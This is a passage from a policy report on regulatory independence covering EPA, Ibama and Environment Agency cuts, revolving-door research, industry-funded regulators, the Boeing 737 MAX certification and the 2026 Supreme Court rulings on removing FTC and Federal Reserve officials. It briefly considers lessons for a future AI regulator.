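Other federal and state agencies had also relied on the office's programme for assessing how chemicals affect health. Harvard EELP's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026) describes the programme's future as unclear. The unit that replaced the office is part of the administrator's own office, and an EPA official acknowledged that the administration's priorities influence its research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). In August 2026 the agency published its air pollution data without the usual estimates of cancer risk (Mulkey,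 2026, *EPA’s cancer-risk data has gone dark*). The closure may not have caused that omission, but a research office outside the administrator's control would have been better placed to object.

The agency also punished open dissent. It placed on leave and investigated close to 150 employees who had signed a protest letter. It later fired some and sought to suspend many others, according to Bogardus (2026), in *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*. They were a small part of a workforce of thousands, but the rest of the staff could see what happened to them.

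The effect on enforcement is disputed. The EPA (2026) reported concluding 2,127 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years. According to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, the agency also counted 8,300 inspections, the second-highest total in eight years. Critics, using the agency's own data, say enforcement has collapsed. Perkins (2026), in *Enforcement of laws against polluters nearly non-existent in US, analysis finds*, reports one Clean Air Act consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) between January 2025 and January 2026, compared with 22 in President Biden's first year and 26 in the first year of Trump's first term. NPR (2026) reports that the number of new lawsuits was 76 per cent lower than in Biden's first year.

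Both accounts can be accurate, because most civil cases are administrative cases, which the agency settles itself, and their number rose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* found that penalties in administrative cases were much lighter and that there were fewer court cases, which deal with the most serious offenders. The environmental data group EDGI found no penalty in 71 per cent of the cases that the agency began and settled in the administration's first year. Counting concluded cases also credits the new leadership with work that began under the old one. Fiscal year 2025 started in October 2024, more than three months before Trump took office.

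The Union of Concerned Scientists found fewer inspections than in 2024 in every category, with a drop of 36 per cent for toxic substances. The New Republic's *The Quiet Way Trump Has Made Life Easier for Polluters* reports declines of 15 per cent for drinking water and 5 per cent for water pollution. The year could still be the second best of the past eight for inspections, because the pandemic kept inspectors at home for part of that time.

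As in the 1980s, enforcement fell by more than the loss of staff would explain. At least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within a year, but the number of lawsuits fell by 76 per cent. Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA’s Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds* reports that senior officials told staff to issue fewer violation notices, and that the EPA adopted a "compliance first" policy in December 2025. The EPA's spokesperson defended the policy as a quicker way to get companies to obey the law than "overzealous enforcement". The Justice Department later renamed its environment division the Energy and Natural Resources Division and gave it the task of "unleashing American energy", according to SEJ's *DOJ’s Environmental Enforcement Collapsed Under Trump 2.0; Lawyers Exit* (2026).

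### Brazil's Ibama

Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental agency, polices illegal logging in the Amazon. The agency had already shrunk before Jair Bolsonaro, whom it had once fined for illegal fishing, became president in January 2019. Its number of enforcement agents fell from about 1,300 in 2010 to about 600 by 2019. In February 2019 Bolsonaro's environment minister dismissed 21 of the agency's 27 state superintendents, and many of the posts stood empty for months.

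Observatório do Clima, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, calculated that Ibama spent only 41 per cent of its enforcement budget of 219 million reais in 2021. Before Bolsonaro took office, the agency usually spent between 86 and 92 per cent. Most of the reduction in spending therefore did not show up in the budget that Brazil's congress approved.

Enforcement of fines also became much weaker. A decree in April 2019 offered offenders a conciliation hearing before their cases could proceed, but officials held very few. Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais found that offenders paid an average of 688 deforestation fines a year in the Amazon from 2014 to 2018, compared with 74 in 2019 and 13 in 2020. The area of forest cleared each year rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021.

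President Lula's government, which took office in January 2023, reversed much of this. By the government's count, violation notices for forest crimes in the Amazon that year were roughly double the average under Bolsonaro. In 2025 the Amazon Fund, which foreign donors largely finance, granted Ibama more than 800 million reais for enforcement. Annual deforestation fell to about 5,800 square kilometres by 2025.

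Enforcement was probably not the only reason deforestation fell. It still fell in 2024, when Ibama's staff stopped much of their field work for months in a dispute over pay. Landowners may have responded to the change of government, or to limits on credit for farms with illegal clearings. The number of fines is therefore better evidence than deforestation of what happened to the regulator.

### The Environment Agency in England

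The Environment Agency regulates pollution in England and also builds flood defences. The government's grant for its environmental protection work fell from about £170 million in 2009–10 to about £76 million in 2019–20. In 2014 the agency was planning to cut its total staff from about 11,250 to 9,700. Prosecutions fell from nearly 800 in 2007–08 to 17 in 2020–21. In January 2022 it emerged that managers had told staff to ignore reports of low-impact pollution because there was no money to investigate them.

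The fall in prosecutions overstates how much enforcement declined. The pandemic closed many courts, and after 2010 the agency could accept a company's promise to repair the damage instead of prosecuting. It also concentrated on large cases, such as the one against Southern Water, which was fined a record £90 million in 2021. But when a regulator brings only a few large cases, smaller polluters have little reason to fear prosecution.

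Public anger about sewage in rivers eventually brought back some of the money, mostly for regulating water companies. The agency received higher permit charges from water companies and more grant funding, began recruiting up to 500 extra staff, and planned 10,000 inspections of water company sites for 2025–26.

### Appropriations, longer settlements and levies

Annual appropriations give politicians a regular chance to punish a regulator. They can also protect the regulator when the legislature disagrees with the government, as Congress did over the EPA in 1982 and 2026. That protection depends on who controls the legislature, and it is weaker for a small body inside a large department. The US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models also depends on annual appropriations.

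A multi-year settlement lets a regulator hire specialists without fearing next year's budget vote, and it can keep the regulator's funding steady during a dispute with a minister. However, it locks in cuts as well as increases. Britain's 2010 spending review set departments' budgets for four years, and the Environment Agency's losses were part of that plan. If a settlement covers a whole department, the minister can also move money from the regulator to other parts of the department.

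A levy on regulated companies avoids the yearly budget vote, but it can give those companies influence over the regulator. Governments still control many levies by approving the rates or restricting how the money is spent. The Environment Agency's permit charges traditionally paid for issuing permits and checking compliance, while most of its enforcement depended on the government grant, so cuts to the grant fell on enforcement. In 2025 Parliament allowed the agency to recover enforcement costs from water companies as well. Levies can also be hard to introduce. American states that considered new pollution fees in 1982 told GAO that politicians and industry opposed them and that fees might discourage companies from complying.

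Congress deliberately kept funding for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects the customers of banks and lenders, out of its annual budget vote. Under the 2010 law that created the bureau, its director asks the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau needs, up to a cap. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding arrangement works only if its director is willing to request the money. In January 2018 the acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested nothing for the coming quarter and told the bureau to live off its $177 million reserve. In February 2025 another acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, again declined to request money and told staff to stop almost all work. Two months later the bureau tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but courts blocked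 the plan.

Congress could still reduce the bureau's funding, and in July 2025 it lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. This cut the maximum for the year from $823 million to about $446 million. In November, government lawyers argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money, because the law allowed payments only from the Federal Reserve's earnings and the Federal Reserve was making losses. A federal judge rejected this argument in December, and Vought requested money in January 2026.

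The CFPB's funding protected it well against a hostile Congress as long as the president supported the bureau, but poorly against a director who wanted to shrink it. An ordinary appropriation might have been safer in that respect, because a 1974 law generally requires an administration to spend what Congress has appropriated, whereas the CFPB's law left the amount to the director. An automatic transfer with a minimum as well as a maximum would fix this weakness, though a legislature could still repeal it.

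### Deliberate pressure or austerity

Regulators also lose money when a government cuts spending everywhere. The American cuts of 2013 and 2014, which Nash and colleagues describe as part of a reduction across government agencies, are a fairly clear example. The EPA has been shrinking for a long time under presidents of both parties. Its staff peaked in 1999, according to Sellers and colleagues. *After years of decline, the Biden administration says environmental enforcement is on the upswing* (Daly and Phillis, 2023) reports that cuts more than a decade earlier had removed about 950 enforcement posts, and that the Biden administration planned to restore about 300 of them. Some of the missing inspectors were therefore lost before the current government took office.

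Budget records can help distinguish interference from austerity if they cover several agencies and every stage of spending. Equal cuts across government suggest austerity, while a much deeper cut to one regulator needs explaining. The records also need to show whether the government asked for the cut, whether the legislature approved it, and how much the regulator then spent. Ibama's unspent money is a stronger sign of interference than a smaller budget would have been, because a government short of cash can save money without appointing people who leave enforcement funds unused.

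Personnel records show which offices lost people and why they left. Vacancies spread evenly across offices are likely the result of a general hiring freeze. Losses concentrated among scientists or enforcement lawyers suggest that those jobs were cut deliberately, especially if managers refused requests to fill them. Internal instructions can be the most direct evidence of an intent to weaken enforcement. For example, an order to issue fewer violation notices is hard to explain as a budget measure because it saves little money.

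On these tests, the English case looks mostly like austerity. The government cut many public bodies after 2010, and although it chose to cut pollution work deeply, nobody has shown that it did so to protect particular polluters. Bolsonaro's treatment of Ibama was largely deliberate, although the agency had already lost agents before he took office. The EPA case since 2025 is mixed. The administration reduced the whole federal workforce, so the fall in the EPA's total staff proves little about its attitude to the regulator. The investigation of dissenters and the orders to enforce less are much better evidence of deliberate pressure.

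The records needed for such a judgement are often missing. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the agency's annual reports left out how often companies broke the law and how often staff dealt with violations informally. It recommended a workforce analysis to establish whether the agency had enough enforcement staff. Without such an analysis, a government can call any cut an efficiency gain. The agency has since stopped publishing data on individual criminal cases, according to EDGI, so outsiders cannot check its claim to have obtained sentences for 99 defendants in 2025.

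## Influence from industry through jobs, fees and expertise

A regulator that is protected from ministers can still depend on the companies it regulates. Its staff may hope to work for them, its income may come from them, and it may have to take their word on technical questions that its staff lack the expertise to check. Protection from politicians can even give companies more reason to seek influence over a regulator, because one that decides freely can do more for them.

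Each kind of dependence is likely to affect different decisions. If officials go easy on future employers, they will probably favour companies that are hiring, mostly in decisions that outsiders seldom check. If fees influence the regulator, it will probably favour the companies that pay the most or could most easily stop paying. A regulator that depends on companies for knowledge may be strict about everything it understands and still miss the danger in a new design.

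Researchers disagree about whether the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, makes officials more lenient or stricter. Officials may do favours for companies in the hope of a job. But companies may instead hire officials for their expertise, which gives ambitious officials a reason to take on hard cases and win them. This second motive may also harm the public, because officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated rules.

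### Patent examiners

The best evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Inventors usually apply for patents through law firms, which also hire many of the office's examiners. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office allocates applications within each specialist unit roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Supervisors checked junior examiners' decisions only lightly, and the cover page of each letter named the examiner and the law firm.

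Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a simple model:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the protection the examiner grants a firm's client, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm. Together, η and ε are the protection the examiner thinks the application deserves. If examiners favour firms they want to work for, θ is greater than zero. Estimating θ is difficult because η may rise with x, since an examiner who admires a firm's work may both approve more of its applications and want to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore compared how each examiner treated different firms, and accounted for some firms filing better applications than others.

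Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Those who later joined law firms were also slightly more generous to all applicants. Together, these effects mean that a firm that would normally win 63 of 100 applications, the average in the data, would win about 79 if its future employees examined them.

Several further tests make admiration an unlikely explanation. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might have looked for work too. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later joined law firms favoured firms near their old universities, which they had chosen long before they saw any applications, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to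 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker applications got through. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or a habit of being nice to possible employers, would produce the same pattern without an explicit deal.

### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, often leave for firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them later joined private law firms. The researchers measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the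 lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but were no tougher on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. When the future employer ranked at the 75th percentile for such work rather than the median, damages were 28 per cent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4 per cent more likely. Presumably these firms want to hire lawyers who know how the SEC wins cases.

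Some evidence also pointed to favours. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were weaker enforcers on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, an employer probably values contacts inside the agency more than skill in court.

The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, and the agency does not release data on the companies it investigated and let go. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. He said POGO had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. The study could miss favours that officials did for companies at that stage.

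A larger study of bank supervision found a similar result. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More supervisors moved to the private sector in the states and years with more serious enforcement actions, whereas fewer should have moved if banks mainly reward favours. Banks may need more help with the rules when enforcement is strict, which would make supervisors' knowledge more valuable. But Lucca and colleagues accept that the test is crude, since it compares overall numbers of moves and cannot detect whether a particular supervisor spared a particular bank.

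This limitation may explain much of the disagreement with the patent study. Tabakovic and Wollmann examined how the same official treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers' general toughness. A lawyer could build a reputation by winning large cases and still go easy on one prospective employer. Who sees the decision also matters, because many potential employers notice a big court victory, while a patent refusal mostly annoys the firm that filed the application.

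Companies' hiring decisions do not show whether they want former regulators for their knowledge of the rules or for their influence over the people who enforce them. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio) found that firms appointed 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators after a typical increase in the restrictions that applied to them. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that when financial firms announced such a hire, their shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to their industry, but investors would welcome either benefit. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and that judgement is still fair. However, the patent study has the strongest design and found clear favouritism, and its conditions are common in safety regulation, where officials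 make many low-profile decisions about companies that might hire them.

### Levies and fees

Money from industry threatens independence more when a company can stop paying or take its business elsewhere. A company has to pay a levy even if it dislikes the regulator's decisions. By contrast, a company that sells bonds chooses and pays the agency that rates them, so a strict agency may lose the customer to a rival.

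Credit rating agencies once charged investors, and their switch to charging bond issuers let researchers test whether ratings depend on who pays. Moody's switched in 1970, but Standard & Poor's did not do so for corporate bonds until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match, mainly for bonds that promised higher fees or were of lower quality. Competition can make the problem worse. Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. In the financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

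Analysts' careers add to the problem but seem to matter less. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study of analysts who joined companies whose credit they had rated. The analysts had given these companies higher ratings, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Compulsory fees can still compromise a regulator's independence if companies can choose which regulator they pay. American banks paid fees to their supervisor but could change supervisors by changing the type of licence they held. In March 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Washington Mutual, the office's largest payer, provided 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue from 2003 to 2008 and then became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office in 2010. Kisin and Manela studied this office and another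 bank supervisor, using points where the marginal fee rate changed, and found that banks that paid higher fees met more lenient regulation and took more risk.

Companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States cannot choose their regulator. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now provide about two thirds of its budget for regulating human medicines. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers and approve drugs sooner. But the law authorising the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over targets, including review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. This is better evidence that deadlines cause harm than that fees do, since a legislature could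 impose the same deadlines on an agency funded by taxes. The finding does suggest that companies gain influence when they help negotiate the terms of the fees.

The safest way for industry to fund a regulator, including one for AI, therefore seems to be a permanent levy that no company can escape by changing regulators, at a rate set without the companies' agreement. The levy should also not depend heavily on one or two companies, because the regulator could lose much of its income if one of them failed or left the market.

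### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which it approved in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Fees cannot explain this failure, the most serious in recent American aviation regulation, because the FAA gets most of its money from taxes and does not charge Boeing for certifying its aircraft.

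The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. Manufacturers know their own aircraft best, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. Between 2010 and 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, so delegation itself did not make flying dangerous. However, the FAA changed the system in 2005. It had previously appointed individual engineers, who were in regular contact with its staff. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed the engineers, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists.

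The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows how much of the MAX's certification the FAA delegated to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had meant to keep new and safety-critical designs for its own staff. It at first kept the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those to Boeing too. The FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

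These employees still depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who responded perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

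*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first 737 MAX crash, and the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent. Following the process therefore did not protect the FAA's independence, because the process itself left the agency dependent on Boeing for the facts.

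The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed regulatory capture. Its report, written by Democratic staff, found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, was critical too. It found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the MAX was being recertified after the crashes.

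Ignorance explains the FAA's failure over MCAS better than favouritism does, since officials cannot deliberately overlook a danger they do not know about. But the FAA had let that ignorance develop. Manufacturers had pressed the agency to delegate more. In February 2017, a month before it approved the MAX, its engineers' unions warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. In a later survey, an FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". An AI regulator could be at a similar disadvantage, because AI companies control access to their models.

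### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain work for a time after they leave. In the United States, federal officials paid above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer for one year. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used the payroll records of 22 million federal employees to test whether officials avoided crossing the pay threshold.

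Salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies, where an estimated 49 per cent of staff gave up an average of $6,400 a year to escape the ban. The exact share is uncertain (an earlier draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues put it at 31 per cent), but the behaviour itself is hard to doubt, because SEC salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the agency's exemption from the rule ended in 2013. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff do the same under a similar rule.

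The agencies with clusters also had more freedom from elected politicians. For example, they could issue rules without White House review and file their own lawsuits. This suggests that legal independence makes officials more valuable to industry, although these agencies also dealt with industries that paid better.

The ban nevertheless seems to work on the people it covers. After it began to apply at the SEC, lawyers above the threshold took more enforcement action. This suggests that the prospect of an outside job had made them more lenient, the opposite of what deHaan and colleagues found on average for trial lawyers. Both results may be right, since the two studies cover different periods and decisions, and the lawyers above the threshold were highly paid.

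A short ban appears to deter few recruits. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, extending the ban from one year to two reduced leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it increased leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. These effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the salary threshold. A rule that covered particular jobs instead of salaries would be harder to avoid but would probably deter more recruits. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that fewer new candidates stood for American state legislatures after states restricted what legislators could do after leaving office. Such rules may deter technical specialists even more, since they already have better-paid alternatives.

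Most bans also leave a large gap. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise the firm's clients behind the scenes. A ban on all work for regulated companies would close that gap, but it would be much harder on the official, who might need a salary for the length of the ban.

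### Pay, disclosure and technical staff

Better pay could make officials less eager to leave, though much depends on how an agency raises it. Early departures seem to be becoming more common. In Lucca and colleagues' data on bank regulators, 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The best-educated staff left soonest.

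Between 1981 and 2006 nine American financial regulators replaced near-automatic pay rises with rises based on performance, partly to keep their best people. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) used records on 30,000 employees to compare them with regulators that had not yet switched. Voluntary departures rose by 43 to 57 per cent. Staff contributed to more new regulatory documents, which probably made their ability more visible to outside employers. Those who left earned starting salaries 53 to 69 per cent higher than comparable leavers elsewhere. Some staff also distrusted the new evaluations or disliked the less predictable pay.

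Those who stayed tended to be more committed to public service, which may have made the agencies harder to capture. But a technical regulator can't easily replace specialists who have good outside offers. The study also doesn't count against paying specialists more, because it tested a change in how agencies set pay, not a general raise. A higher fixed salary would avoid the uncertainty that led some people to leave, though it would cost more and might still be less than the industry pays.

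Requiring disclosure of contacts is less restrictive. Former SEC employees must file a statement if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving, and 455 did so between 2001 and 2012. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) reports that former staff routinely helped companies influence rules, resist investigations and win exemptions. The filings let outsiders ask questions about particular cases, but they do not cover informal advice, and there is little evidence that they change officials' decisions. The patent office does not require examiners to record their interviews with law firms, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could not study them. Publishing a record of all such contacts would probably deter few recruits, because it would not stop anyone from taking another job.

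To understand how MCAS worked, the FAA needed more engineers of its own, involved early enough to question the design. Disclosure and cooling-off periods would not have given it that knowledge. The House committee concluded that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. That conclusion benefits from hindsight, but it is plausible because the software relied on a single sensor and could overpower the pilots. In-house experts still depend on companies to supply accurate data, as the fraud at Chubu Electric showed.

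Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. That gives the agency more control over who does the work, but no more engineers. Boeing would most like to hire the engineers best able to challenge it. A regulator that builds its own expertise therefore has to pay enough to keep it, and a long cooling-off period could make those engineers harder to recruit.

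## When governments dismiss, merge or abolish regulators

The bluntest way to control a regulator is to dismiss the people who run it, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about such dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices held that Congress may not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal by the president. In *Trump v. Cook*, a different majority of five kept Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in post while she fights an attempt to dismiss her. On paper, FTC heads and Federal Reserve governors had similar protection, since both had long fixed terms and the president could remove them only for cause.

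The US Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had upheld the same rule for the same agency in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case, and then overruled the 1935 decision.

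### The majority's reasons and the dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the text of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and requires him to make sure that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do that alone. Roberts argued that the officials who help are using the president's power, so the president answers for what they do and must be able to remove those he no longer trusts. The Constitution doesn't mention this power of removal, so Roberts relied on history. His main evidence was a debate in 1789, when the first Congress accepted that the president could dismiss the heads of the first government departments.

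In 1935 the Court avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and therefore not executive. Roberts thought this made no sense for an agency that now enforces about 80 statutes. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. The Court had already narrowed the 1935 exception, for example by refusing in 2020 to extend it to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

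Roberts also doubted that such agencies are independent in any useful sense. He argued that officials whom the president can't dismiss often become more dependent on Congress, and that voters no longer know whom to blame for bad decisions. His point about Congress is the weaker one. Congress controls agencies' money and can summon their heads, but hundreds of legislators who disagree with each other can't direct an agency as easily as one president can.

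Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which two other justices joined. She argued that more than a dozen presidents and many Congresses had relied on the 1935 ruling to build dozens of agencies, and that judges should let elected politicians decide how much distance a regulator needs from the White House. She thought the president already had enough control over the FTC, since he could choose its chair and influence its budget, and its priorities had changed under each recent administration. These facts also suggest that protection from dismissal gave the FTC less independence than its defenders sometimes claim.

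Sotomayor pointed out that other safeguards are much weaker without that protection. A president can get round a party-balance rule by dismissing every commissioner from the other party, and can cut any seven-year term short. Enough dismissals would leave a commission with only its chair. The FTC had only two commissioners when the Court ruled. Among the other exposed agencies, Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which all deal with physical safety.

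Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shared one of the dissenters' worries. Congress gave these agencies great power believing that presidents would not control them, and now presidents do. Congress gave the power away by simple majorities, but a president would probably veto any attempt to take it back, so Congress would need two thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants courts to limit how much lawmaking and judging Congress can hand to agencies. That would restrain the president but leave regulators with less power over companies.

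The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes what legislators can still do. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can also require a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority that the president's party can't reach alone. These rules can stop a commission from acting on a president's wishes, but they can't make it act against them. A president who wanted a safety regulator to do nothing could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum.

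The majority did not define the limits of executive power. Roberts noted that some offices may have no executive power, and he cited an earlier distinction between suing in court and only gathering information. He also left the question of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, for a later case. The dissenters feared that his reasoning could extend to lower-ranking officials and even ordinary civil servants, since many of them use some executive power.

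### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loans. Trump called for her resignation on social media less than 30 minutes later and sent her a dismissal letter on 25 August. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history, and Cook's term was due to run until 2038. A federal court blocked the dismissal on 9 September, so she kept her job.

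Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of these banks' directors, and the president could not control them. The founders thought that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage a national bank's credit. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution must allow an independent bank because the founders had accepted one. The government's lawyers did not dispute this, and only Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck the protection down.

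Thomas nevertheless had a good historical argument. The early banks did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy, and the men who designed the Federal Reserve looked mainly to Germany's central bank as a model. The modern Federal Reserve also has powers much like the FTC's, such as seeking large civil penalties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and the Federal Reserve is for now the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*.

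Fear of the economic consequences probably mattered as well as history. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. Most other regulators lack this protection because attacks on them would disturb markets less.

The Court's ruling gave Cook three practical protections. Judges can review whether a president had cause to remove a governor. The president must also explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline, which a social media post did not do. Finally, a court can keep a governor in office while the case continues. The last protection made the greatest immediate difference, because Slaughter was out of office during much of her case and Cook was not. The Court also let Trump keep a member of the National Labor Relations Board out of her job during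 her lawsuit, but allowed the head of the US Copyright Office to stay in hers.

### What the Cook ruling leaves undecided

The Court did not define cause precisely. The government wanted it to include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook wanted to limit it to a short list of grounds found in other statutes, such as neglect of duty. Roberts rejected both definitions and said the threshold must be substantial and depend on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Judges must also ask whether the charge is evidence of unfitness for the job or just an excuse to find a more agreeable replacement.

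The justices did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true, or whether it would justify her removal if it were. They also left Trump free to try to remove her again after giving her a proper chance to respond. Roberts declined to say that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Moving another regulator into the central bank might therefore not give that regulator the bank's protection.

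Trump has already begun a second attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve Board. After the ruling, the White House told Cook that he was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate her and scheduled a White House hearing for 5 November. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives a later hearing date, 14 December. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that her lawyer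 says she has no legal obligation to attend and won't take part without changes.

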